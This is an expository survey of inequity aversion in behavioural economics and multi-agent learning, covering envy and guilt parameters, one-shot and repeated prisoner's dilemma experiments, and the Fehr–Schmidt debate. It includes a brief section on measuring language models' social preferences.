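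The running average also causes trouble in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though new apples are about to grow. Agents with strong guilt therefore stop eating, and only weak guilt works. Mohamed and colleagues' forward-looking agents add a forecast of each agent's future earnings to the running average. These agents shared both the apples and the cleaning fairly evenly. They also estimated the others' rewards instead of observing them, so they differ from the original agents in two ways. Still, adding the forecast to agents that used estimates roughly doubled the group's total.

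The forecast helps only if agents can see the whole map. When they saw only their surroundings, as in Hughes and colleagues' games, agents without the forecast earned 573 and agents with it earned nothing. The agents with the forecast were judging the others' prospects from parts of the map they had not learned to evaluate.

Another weakness of guilt is that an agent can close a gap by holding back instead of helping. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where cleaning fails half the time. With inequity-averse pairs, both agents cleaned regularly in only two of ten runs. Inequality in these pairs fell mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the cleaner. When agents combined altruism with a dislike of unequal future rewards, both cleaned in nine of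 ten runs.

Inequity aversion can also backfire when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, gave five of ten agents in Harvest 1.5 points per apple and the other five 0.5. The low earners couldn't catch up, suffered constantly from envy and eventually stopped moving, which left the apples to the high earners. When agents instead compared how well each was doing relative to its own best and worst results so far, both types cooperated. But this changes the preference, because an agent that accepts earning a third as much as its neighbour, as long as both are doing well by their own standards, no longer dislikes inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's sense.

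### From agents to people

These simulations can show that a preference is enough to produce cooperation. For example, agents with a simple learning rule and some guilt learn to clean a river. But this doesn't show that people keep rivers clean out of guilt, especially since altruistic agents also learned to clean. The researchers chose values of α and β that worked well rather than values measured in people.

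The early-warning mechanism makes up for a weakness of trial-and-error learning that people may not share. Someone who understands that a stripped orchard won't grow back doesn't need envy as a warning. An experiment could test this by explaining the regrowth rules to only half of the groups. If guilt and envy matter mainly as early warnings, letting players see each other's earnings should help the uninformed groups more.

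### Agents that differ in their concern for others

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied how preferences affect the variety of strategies that agents learn. They used social value orientation, a concept from psychology that expresses concern for others as an angle θ. An agent's utility is

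$$U_i = r_i \cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i} \sin\theta_i$$

where the second reward is the average of everybody else's. An agent at 0° is selfish. At 60° it puts a weight of 0.5 on its own reward and 0.87 on the others'. At −15° the weights are 0.97 and −0.26, which makes it a rival with λ = 0.27. None of these agents dislikes inequality as such, because the weight on the others' reward is the same whether the agent is ahead or behind.

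Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and four selfish agents for comparison. The agents met in pairs to play repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and two related games. Before each meeting, each agent collected green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection, and its share of green tokens set its probability of cooperating. The researchers measured diversity by how much the average mix of tokens differed between agents.

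In all three games, the selfish agents ended up with similar mixes. The mixes varied among the agents with different angles, and those with larger angles collected a larger share of green tokens. The same happened in a five-player game where some mushrooms feed the player who eats them and others feed the rest of the group.

When Gros's identical agents did not compare payoffs, they spread out over many strategies, because crowding lowered the payoff of choosing the same strategy as others. Selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma do not have this reason to choose different strategies.

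More variety in the group didn't lead to more reciprocity. In this prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), selfish players could sustain cooperation under grim trigger at any δ of at least 0.5, but the selfish agents learned to defect whatever their partner did. Agents at 60° and 75° prefer to cooperate in a single round even with a defector, so they don't need to cooperate conditionally. When Madhushani and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against the mixed group, it also learned always to defect, because nobody in the group would have rewarded it for cooperating.

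### Language models

Researchers set the preferences of the agents described so far, but they must infer a language model's preferences from its choices. *neuralFOMO* (2025) proposes measures of envy for this purpose and notes that few studies test whether models care how their results compare with others'.

Existing estimates are hard to use for repeated games. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) infers envy (α) from the offers a model refuses in one-shot ultimatum games and guilt (β) from the offers it makes. The estimate of guilt is unsound because a proposer with no guilt also makes generous offers if it expects low ones to be refused. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a single weight on the gap between two players' cumulative payoffs. The weight is positive if the model dislikes inequality and negative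 if it likes it, but it can't separate envy from guilt.

It is also doubtful whether language models have stable preferences to measure. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, describe work by Cook and co-authors that estimated models' inequality aversion and patience. The estimates changed with the wording of the task, and the models' preferences became less stable in complex tasks that unfold over time. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) also finds that earlier models differed more from people in repeated trust games than in one-shot ones.

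*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests current models in games similar to Cleanup and Harvest, and none fully resolves either dilemma. One agent reasoned, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The agents saw only their own rewards, so they had little basis for envy or guilt. Showing them each other's earnings, as Hughes and colleagues did with their agents, would be a simple test of whether comparison changes how they play.

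## One-shot experiments that measure envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues could set their agents' α to 5, but economists have to infer people's α and β from their choices. They prefer one-shot games for this because the players have no future dealings to protect.

### Reading α and β from choices

A responder in an ultimatum game reveals her envy through the lowest offer she accepts. Experimenters often ask her in advance what she would do with every possible offer, so they don't have to wait for a proposer to make a low one. With £20 to divide, she is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of s when s − α(20 − 2s) = 0, which gives

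$$\alpha = \frac{s}{2(10-s)}$$

Suppose she accepts £7 but refuses £6. If we put her point of indifference halfway between, at £6.50, her α is 6.5/7, or about 0.93. The measure gets coarser as offers approach the equal split. Someone who accepts £9 but refuses £8 has an α of about 2.8, and we know only that α is at least 4.5 for someone who insists on £10.

Guilt is harder to measure. The ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5, and a proposer's offer in the ultimatum game depends partly on what she expects responders to refuse. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, therefore gave dictators a list of 21 choices. One option was always £20 for the dictator and nothing for the recipient. The other was an equal payment of x each, with x rising from £0 to £20. The unequal option is worth 20 − 20β to her, so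 the x at which she is indifferent gives

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{x}{20}$$

A dictator who keeps the £20 when the alternative is £9 each, but gives it up for £10 each, is indifferent at about £9.50 each, which puts her β at about 0.525.

Neither calculation can produce a negative number. Blanco and colleagues set β to zero for the six of their 61 subjects who never switched to the equal option. These six left the recipient with nothing even when the alternative was £20 for both, so they may have been indifferent to the recipient's payoff or may have preferred to be ahead.

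### The same people in four games

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), who had no such data on individuals, inferred α from responders' refusals and β from proposers' offers in earlier ultimatum games, and suggested four types of people.

| Share of people | α | β | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% |

The averages are 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β. Different people played the two roles, so Fehr and Schmidt couldn't tell from the data whether envious people also feel more guilt, and they assumed that they do.

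Blanco and colleagues tested this by having the same 72 people, none of them economists, play four games: the ultimatum game, the modified dictator game, a two-player common fund, and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid £14 each and mutual defection £10 each, while a lone defector got £17 and the cooperator £7. Subjects played each game once, made decisions for both roles and learned no results until the end, when a random draw decided which game was paid. The researchers dropped 11 people whose answers had no single switching point.

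The distribution of envy (α) was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. Guilt (β) was stronger than they had assumed, with 56% of subjects at a β of 0.5 or more instead of 40%. The two parameters were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 subjects had a lower α than β. Starting to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is safer for those 23 than for money-maximisers. Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule this out because they require α to be at least as large as β.

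Bland and colleagues took α = 1.2 and β = 0.5 to be the medians of this experiment, but these values are closer to the means, which *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) gives as 1.18 and 0.47. The medians are about 0.61 and 0.53, based on the counts that Blanco and colleagues report. The mean of α is much higher than its median because eight subjects accepted nothing below an equal split. Blanco and colleagues assigned them α = 4.5, the lowest value consistent with their answers, and those eight account for about half of the mean. The median subject was therefore about half as envious as the player with α = 1.2.

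Blanco and colleagues used each subject's α and β to predict that subject's other decisions. The table compares these predictions with what the subjects did.

| Decision | Who should make it | Number predicted | Number observed | Observed among those who should | Observed among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | at least 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
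| Put nothing in the common fund | β below 0.3 | at least 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Cooperate with a cooperator | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

In the first three rows, the model predicts the totals roughly correctly, but not each person's choices. In the last row, people with more guilt were more likely to repay cooperation, as the model predicts, but far fewer people repaid it overall than predicted.

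The result for first movers matters most for repeated games. If players know how many others have enough guilt to repay cooperation, an envious player should be more afraid to cooperate first, just as envy raises the risk-dominance threshold in the repeated game. Yet about a third of both low-envy and high-envy subjects cooperated as first movers. Those who did were mostly people who also repaid cooperation, which Blanco and colleagues attribute to a tendency to expect others to be like oneself. Such differences in expectations could easily hide an effect of envy.

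Measurement error may explain some of the failure, since each parameter comes from a single switching point. But the subjects' choices weren't random, since those who repaid cooperation also offered more in the ultimatum game and gave more to the common fund. Blanco and colleagues conclude that α and β stand in for different motives in different games, and that a person can have one of these motives without the others.

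### Later estimates of envy and guilt

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles. Their averages, which give more weight to more precise estimates, are 0.47 for α (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and 0.33 for β (0.27 to 0.40). The average for envy is almost 50% lower than Fehr and Schmidt's original figure, and the average for guilt is nearly the same. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that researchers had published selectively. When they corrected for that possibility, the averages were 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β, so guilt was stronger than envy.

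Estimates of envy and guilt differ widely between kinds of experiment. In games where the other person also makes a decision, such as the ultimatum game, the unweighted mean of α is 0.63. In tasks where one person chooses between payments for herself and somebody else, it is 0.12, and the median is slightly negative. The mean β, which measures guilt, is lower in games (0.11) than in individual choices (0.31). The studies had different participants, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the size of the gap in α suggests that much of the measured envy is a reaction to what the other person did.

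Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, measured envy and guilt separately. They asked 174 Swiss university students to make many choices between payments for themselves and another person, in some cases after that person had treated them kindly or unkindly. A statistical procedure then sorted the students into types that were not defined in advance, and three types fit the data best. For the two altruistic types, the table's β values are converted from how much people would pay to give the other person a dollar when they were ahead. The α values are those that Nunnari and Pozzi list for the study.

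| Type | Share of students | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | 0.44 | about 0 |

A negative α means a person will pay to help somebody who is better off. Nine in ten students belonged to a type with a negative α. The remaining tenth were purely envious, and no type disliked inequality in both directions.

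Students may be unusual in this respect. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller in which about two thirds of 3,500 people in a German internet panel disliked both being behind and being ahead. The average in Nunnari and Pozzi's data may understate how common envy is, since 33 of their 42 experiments used college students.

Bruhin and colleagues predicted individuals' behaviour better than Blanco and colleagues did. Knowing only a student's type, they could predict how that student would behave in trust games and in games with rewards and punishments almost as well as with separate estimates for each student. Having data on many choices per person probably helped. Their model wrongly predicted that the envious type would never repay trust, since this type puts no value on the other person's payoff. In fact, these students did repay it when the cost was moderate.

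### Did Fehr and Schmidt choose parameters to fit?

Fehr and Schmidt used their four types to explain results from several other games, which led to a long and bitter dispute. Shaked (2005) argued in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* that the ultimatum game doesn't determine the parameters. About 40% of proposers had offered an equal split, which implies only that their β is at least 0.5, but Fehr and Schmidt assigned all of them a β of 0.6.

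Shaked showed that the model's fit to one experiment depends on giving the guiltiest 40% of people a β of 0.6. In that experiment, a proposer made an offer to five responders who competed to accept it, and in about 80% of cases the proposer ended up with nearly everything. The model predicts this outcome if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer is willing to take nearly everything, which requires a β below 5/6. With 30% of people selfish, the probability that at least one of the five responders is selfish is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the highest β is 0.6, every proposer is willing, so the prediction is also 83%, close to the observed figure. If the guiltiest 40% had a β of 0.84 instead, which fits the ultimatum data equally well, the prediction would fall to 50%. In Shaked's view, the parameter had been set partly from this experiment, so the experiment could no longer confirm the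 model.

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study of loose scientific practice. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt, in three later papers on contracts, had switched to a distribution in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution that fits. In their 1999 article, they had called the exercise a first test and "rather crude". They later simplified the distribution because solving the contract games with four types would have been very tedious, and they used the same simplified version in all three papers. They also pointed out that some of their results don't depend on the distribution. The model predicts that voluntary bonuses work better than generous wages paid in advance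 whatever the mix of selfish and fair people, and this is what they found.

Neither side persuaded the other. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked replied, in a rejoinder also titled *Experimental Economics*, that their critics had not challenged any of the critique's facts. Shaked had also complained that Fehr and Schmidt described the same calculation as crude in 1999 and as accurate in a later survey, and the quotations support him on this.

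Blanco and colleagues measured β directly, which helps answer the question the ultimatum game left open. They found that 11% of subjects, not 40%, were above 0.83. With that share in Shaked's calculation and everything else unchanged, the model predicts the lopsided outcome in about 74% of cases, not far from 80%. So Fehr and Schmidt's choice of 0.6 was unsupported when they made it, but it distorted the prediction much less than Shaked's alternative suggests. Their assumption that envy and guilt go together has held up worse. Shaked had noted that ultimatum data of this kind can't be used to determine how the two combine, and Blanco and colleagues found no connection between them.

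### Efficiency and care for the worst-off

Other critics accept that people care about others' payoffs but doubt that they care about equality. Charness and Rabin (2002) found that subjects cared more about raising total payoffs, especially the payoffs of people who had little, than about reducing differences.

With three people, these motives can conflict. Suppose Ann gets 8 either way and chooses whether the other two get 14 and 4 or 11 and 3. The first option has the larger total and is better for the poorest person. But it puts the richest person 6 ahead of Ann instead of 3, and reduces her lead over the poorest only from 5 to 4. A Fehr–Schmidt player chooses the second option whenever 3α is greater than β. This is true of anyone who feels some envy and whose α is at least as large as their β.

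Engelmann and Strobel (2004) had subjects choose between ways of dividing money among three people, with the options designed to separate the possible motives. A mixture of self-interest, concern for the total payoff and concern for the worst-off person could explain most of the decisions. Fehr and Schmidt's model did better than Bolton and Ockenfels's, but apparently only because it often predicts the same choices as concern for the worst-off. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt responded in 2006 that economics students may value the total payoff more than other people do, so the result may not generalise.

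In two-player games the same motives are hard to tell apart from envy and guilt. Blanco and colleagues show that if a player also gains γ units of utility for every unit of the combined payoff, her choices are those of a Fehr–Schmidt player with

$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha-\gamma}{1+2\gamma}, \qquad \tilde\beta = \frac{\beta+\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

A person with γ = 0.2 who doesn't mind inequality will therefore appear to have an α of −0.14 and a β of 0.14, which are not far from the values for Bruhin and colleagues' moderate altruists. Care for the worst-off also looks like guilt when a player is ahead, because her partner is then the worst-off. When she is behind, she is the worst-off herself, so this motive adds no envy.

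The formulas for a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma need only the apparent α and β, whatever motives produce them. The sign of α matters because α can be negative, which makes cooperating less risky for that player.

### Reciprocity and moral concern

A high α may also reflect a wish to punish a greedy proposer, and the gap between games and individual choices in Nunnari and Pozzi's data suggests that this motive is strong. Bruhin and colleagues found a more modest effect. When ahead, their average student would pay 33 cents to give the other person a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that person had been kind. That increase is substantial, but they conclude that concern about how money is divided matters more than reciprocity.

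A refusal might also express a moral principle. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) model moral concern as a weight κ that a player puts on the payoff she would get if her partner also followed her strategy. She puts the remaining weight, 1 − κ, on her actual payoff, and she may also feel envy and guilt. They prove that such a player refuses positive offers if and only if she feels envy (α > 0). Moral concern alone isn't enough, because refusing would earn her nothing even if everybody did it.

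But moral concern makes an envious player more demanding. As long as she offers at least as much as she demands, a deal with a copy of herself goes through, so her demand doesn't affect the moral part of her utility. Only the weight on her actual payoff has fallen, which makes refusing less costly to her. She then refuses any share below

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\kappa+2\alpha}$$

At α = 0.5, the limit is 25% without moral concern and 33% at κ = 0.5. An experimenter who applied the standard formula to the 33% limit would conclude that the second player's α is 1, twice its true value. Moral concern can therefore inflate a measurement of envy, although in this model it can't make a player without envy appear envious.

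The proof doesn't exclude reciprocity, because the model contains no reaction to intentions. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe list reciprocity, anger and frustration among other researchers' explanations. They also used data from an earlier experiment to predict who would refuse low offers, and found two types, one that gives nothing in a dictator game and one that gives a substantial share. So responders with the same threshold can differ widely in how they treat a partner who is behind.

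### Putting the estimates into a repeated-game formula

The choice of estimate strongly affects the theory's predictions. The table applies the two formulas for the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the running example (T = 10, R = 6, P = 3, S = 0), with payoffs compared round by round.

| Source of the estimates | α | β | Critical δ | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
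| Fehr and Schmidt (1999), means | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Blanco and colleagues, means | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Blanco and colleagues, medians | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, weighted means | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, games only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, individual choices only | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Every set of estimates lowers the critical discount factor, so the claim that guilt makes cooperation easier to sustain holds whichever set is used. The claim that envy makes cooperation riskier to start is much less secure, because the effect is strong with the means from Blanco and colleagues, almost disappears with their medians, and reverses with the estimates from individual choices.

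It is unclear which row to use. A repeated game involves another person's decisions, which is a reason to use estimates from games. But if those estimates include anger at unfair treatment, α and β will change with the history of play, whereas the formulas hold them constant. The average student in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment has a β of about 0.25 towards a stranger and up to 0.33 towards someone who has been kind. That change alone would lower the critical discount factor in the running example from 0.33 to 0.18.

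Averages also mislead because cooperation needs two people. The mean β in Blanco and colleagues' experiment was 0.47, and two players with that β could cooperate in the running example at any discount factor, since the cutoff is 0.4. But only 62% of subjects were above the cutoff, so both players would be above it in about 38% of randomly matched pairs. Even this may be too high, because the dictator game overstated how many people would repay cooperation. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, 23 of 61 subjects repaid cooperation, though a β of 0.3 should have been enough. Based on those choices, at most 14% of pairs would consist of two people with enough guilt to cooperate without any threat.

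## Repeated experiments where cooperation pays both players equally

Estimates of α and β from one-shot games vary too much to predict how people will behave in a repeated game, so the theory needs testing in repeated games. When cooperation pays both players equally, guilt should discourage a player from betraying a cooperator, and envy should make her wary of being exploited. In some of the earliest laboratory games, however, players seemed to be motivated by rivalry.

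### Giving up money to stay ahead

Between 1959 and 1962, Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues had pairs of subjects play games with many different payoffs. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay on these largely forgotten experiments, focuses on a game the researchers called Game H4. The player's own payoff is listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
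|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In an experiment by Minas and his colleagues, defecting cost a player 1 unit and the partner 3, whatever the partner did. A player who only wanted to maximise their own money would therefore always cooperate, without any threat or promise. Yet at least one player defected in 72% of plays. Minas and his colleagues attributed their subjects' behaviour largely to a wish to maximise the difference between the two payoffs.

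Envy alone can't explain defection against a partner who cooperates. The defector gives up 1 unit to turn a tie into a lead of 2, which is worthwhile only if her β is below −0.5. Against a partner who defects, cooperating is worth 1 − 2α and defecting is worth nothing, so a player with an α above 0.5 prefers to defect. The essay's formal model includes only this second motive, the dislike of being behind. In that model, a player with α = 1.2 and no guilt cooperates if she is at least 58% sure that her partner will. Envious players can therefore end up defecting against each other, but only if they doubt that the other will cooperate. A rival, who subtracts a share of her partner's payoff from her own, defects whatever she expects if that share is more than a third.

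The 72% figure is weaker evidence for either motive than it looks, because at least one player would defect in 75% of plays if both tossed a coin. The essay acknowledges that some subjects may have misunderstood the payoffs or paid little attention, since early laboratories did not routinely use practice rounds or comprehension checks. It still favours the explanation based on comparison, because Scodel and Minas saw the same tendency in other games. A modern version of Game H4 could test that explanation by hiding the partner's payoffs from some subjects. If confusion caused most of the defection, hiding them should make little difference.

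### Does generosity predict cooperation?

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, looked for evidence of social preferences in how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their 278 subjects, mostly students in the Boston area, played about 11 repeated games each, with a new partner every time. In each round, cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8.

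The experimenters also added errors by having the computer reverse a player's choice one time in eight. Players learned when their own choice was reversed but not when their partner's was, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Without errors, grim trigger could sustain cooperation in every treatment, since even a benefit of 3 requires a δ of only 0.67. With errors, permanent defection is the only equilibrium when the benefit is 3, while cooperative equilibria still exist at the higher benefits.

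After the repeated games, subjects divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who would take part in a later experiment. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. Dreber and colleagues compared each subject's gift with their choices in the last four repeated games, when subjects had some experience.

When the benefit was 3, dictators who gave money cooperated more, by an estimated 16 percentage points over all rounds. At the higher benefits, the estimated difference was 4 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At those benefits, selfish dictators were, if anything, slightly less likely than generous ones to always defect.

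This fits the idea that guilt is a substitute for patience, and so makes little difference when future payoffs already give people enough reason to cooperate. But the evidence that the treatments differ is not strong. Only 72 subjects played with a benefit of 3, and the difference in the effect of giving became statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as gender and attitude to risk.

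The dictator game also leaves the half of the theory about envy untested, because a dictator is never behind. Nobody can use these data to check the theory's prediction that envious people will be reluctant to start cooperating.

### Which strategies suit an inequity-averse player?

Dreber and colleagues estimated how many subjects used each of 11 strategies, then calculated how well each strategy did against that mix of opponents, both in money and in Fehr–Schmidt utility with α = 2 and β = 0.6. They compared totals over the whole repeated game. The table shows five of the strategies in two of the treatments. "Suspicious tit-for-tat" defects in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, and "tit-for-two-tats" defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row.

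| Strategy | Benefit 3: share of subjects | Money | Utility | Benefit 8: share of subjects | Money | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 23% | 21.0 | 9.8 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 15% | 2.9 | −0.3 | 0% | 28.8 | 20.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | −3.7 | 7% | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| Grim trigger | 14% | 3.0 | −0.5 | 4% | 24.0 | 14.4 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.5 | −11.3 | 20% | 29.7 | 15.0 |

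At a benefit of 3, people cooperated more than money-maximisers would, but inequity aversion doesn't explain this because permanent defection gives inequity-averse players the highest utility too. At a benefit of 8, the best strategy for an inequity-averse player is suspicious tit-for-tat, which nobody seems to have used. Many people used lenient strategies such as tit-for-two-tats. These earn the most money, but they sometimes let a defector get far ahead, which greatly reduces the utility of a player with an α of 2.

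The result about leniency depends partly on comparing total payoffs. When Dreber and colleagues compared payoffs round by round instead, the best strategy at benefits of 5 and 8 was a lenient version of grim trigger, close to what money-maximisers should choose. Under that comparison, inequity aversion fits the data about as well as self-interest but adds little to the explanation. An α of 2 is also far above most later estimates, although Dreber and colleagues report broadly similar results for three other pairs of parameters.

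Altruism explained behaviour better in the treatment with a benefit of 3, where a player who puts a weight of 0.22 on her partner's payoff would find the common strategies about equally good. At a benefit of 8, the same player should cooperate almost unconditionally, but few people did.

Subjects' own explanations also point to self-interest. In every situation the questionnaire described, at least 69% rated earning the most points in the long run as a stronger reason to cooperate than doing the right thing, and even more rated it above helping their partner. But subjects lose nothing by answering such questions inaccurately, and those who worried about upsetting their partner also cooperated more.

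It remains unclear why between 14% and 23% of subjects always defected at the higher benefits, even though this cost them money. Dreber and colleagues suggest that these subjects wrongly expected everyone else to defect and never found out otherwise. Someone who never cooperates has little chance to learn how others respond to cooperation, especially when errors make those responses harder to interpret.

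A more direct way to detect guilt is to observe choices in a round that players know is the last, because only people with enough guilt will repay cooperation then. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, let subjects in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma make their choice depend on whether the round was the last and on what their partner did. This showed how the same person behaved with and without future rounds. The most common motive for cooperating was strategic.

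### Three types of player

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a much larger dataset and reached a very different conclusion. They reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments with 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factors.

Most earlier studies assumed that each subject follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, apart from occasional slips. In a 2018 survey, for example, Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute about 70% of strategies in most treatments to permanent defection, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Backhaus and Breitmoser instead allowed for subjects who randomise deliberately. Their model with three types of subject fitted better than the best of a huge number of combinations of fixed rules.

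Defectors defect almost all the time. The other two types, cautious and strong cooperators, follow the same rule after the first round. They nearly always cooperate after mutual cooperation, nearly always defect after mutual defection, and randomise when only one player cooperated. In the first round, strong cooperators cooperate more than 90% of the time in most treatments, while cautious ones cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time.

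A higher δ changes how many people belong to each type but hardly changes how each type behaves. As δ rises towards the level at which cooperation is safe enough in money terms, cooperators replace defectors. As it rises further, strong cooperators start to outnumber cautious ones. But after two cooperators have cooperated, they keep doing so even in treatments where δ is too low for grim trigger to be an equilibrium. A money-maximiser in those treatments would defect whatever she believed about her partner.

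To explain this, Backhaus and Breitmoser estimated the preferences and beliefs that would make the cooperators' choices sensible. They also let the model's players misjudge how much the future matters. The best fit came from players who don't look beyond the current round at all, expect their partner to be the same type as themselves, and dislike inequality. In the notation used here, the estimates are α = 0.14 and β = 0.82. (Backhaus and Breitmoser use the two letters the other way round.)

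In the running example, these preferences make exploiting a cooperator worth 1.8 and being exploited worth −1.4. Each round is then a coordination game in which players expect the previous round's outcome to repeat if both cooperated or both defected. If only one cooperated, they are unsure what to expect and play the equilibrium in which both randomise, cooperating about half the time.

The model closes 93% of the gap between random guessing and a perfect fit to the cooperators' estimated strategies. Without inequity aversion or any of the other refinements, it closes 23%. This is strong evidence that something other than the money at stake affects how people continue playing. The evidence for inequity aversion in particular is weaker, because a model of altruism closes about 88% of the gap, and the two models fitted equally well when Backhaus and Breitmoser allowed different parameters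 in every treatment.

### When the future looks like guilt

A β of 0.82 is too high to reflect ordinary guilt. Only about one in nine of Blanco and colleagues' subjects had a β above 0.83 in a one-shot game, but cooperators are far more common than that in many repeated games. The estimate of envy is also well below the averages from one-shot games in which both people make decisions.

Part of the apparent guilt could reflect the value players place on future payoffs. Suppose a money-maximiser plays the running example at δ = 0.75, and both players use grim trigger. If she exploits her partner, she gets 10 now and 3 in every later round, which is worth a steady 4.75 per round. If her partner exploits her, she gets 0 now and 3 in every later round, which is worth a steady 2.25. The table compares these values with those of Backhaus and Breitmoser's short-sighted player.

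| Outcome of this round | Points this round | Value to a far-sighted money-maximiser | Value to a short-sighted player with α = 0.14, β = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player exploits partner | 10 | 4.75 | 1.8 |
| Partner exploits player | 0 | 2.25 | −1.4 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases, each player's best choice is to match her partner's. A researcher who assumed that the far-sighted money-maximiser considered only the current round would conclude that she had a β of about 0.53 and slightly negative envy. Dreber and colleagues could therefore be right that cooperation is mostly strategic, even if a model of inequity aversion fits the same kind of behaviour well.

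This explanation can't be complete. If people calculated the value of the future, their apparent guilt would rise with δ, from about 0.18 at δ = 0.25 to 0.63 at δ = 0.9 in this example. But Backhaus and Breitmoser fitted one pair of parameters to all 32 treatments and found that the cooperators' rule hardly responds to δ.

Their own model has the opposite problem, because it assumes that players never look past the current round and so cannot explain why the discount factor δ strongly affects how many people cooperate in the first place. Perhaps people think about the future when they decide whether to try cooperating, and then follow a familiar rule. They may not adjust that rule to the δ used in a laboratory, because most relationships in daily life last long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

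The two studies also differ in method. Backhaus and Breitmoser point out that Dreber and colleagues tried to explain fixed rules instead of randomised ones, used preset values of α and β, and did not allow for limited foresight. Dreber and colleagues also assume that players know how common each strategy is, while Backhaus and Breitmoser assume that cooperators expect to meet other cooperators and so have much less reason to worry about envy.

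Separating guilt from habit requires evidence from outside the repeated game. Researchers could first measure each subject's β, then check whether subjects with a high β are the ones who keep cooperating when δ is too low to sustain cooperation between money-maximisers. The link between giving and cooperation at a benefit of 3 is a rough version of this test and gives some support to guilt. Announcing the last round is another test, because short-sighted players with strong guilt shouldn't react to it. Reuben and Suetens found that most cooperation is strategic, which is evidence against such players accounting for most of it.

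Backhaus and Breitmoser have since put less emphasis on inequity aversion. In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), they keep the three types but conclude that the strategies can't be explained as responses to expected payoffs. The abstracts of the 2024 revision and the version published in 2026 don't mention inequity aversion. The three types are therefore the firmer result, and inequity aversion is one possible explanation of them.

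### Partners that extort

When two people play each other, it's hard to tell envy from caution, because someone who refuses to cooperate may simply expect her partner to defect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by replacing one player with a computer program whose strategy they know, and making cooperation the most profitable reply to it.

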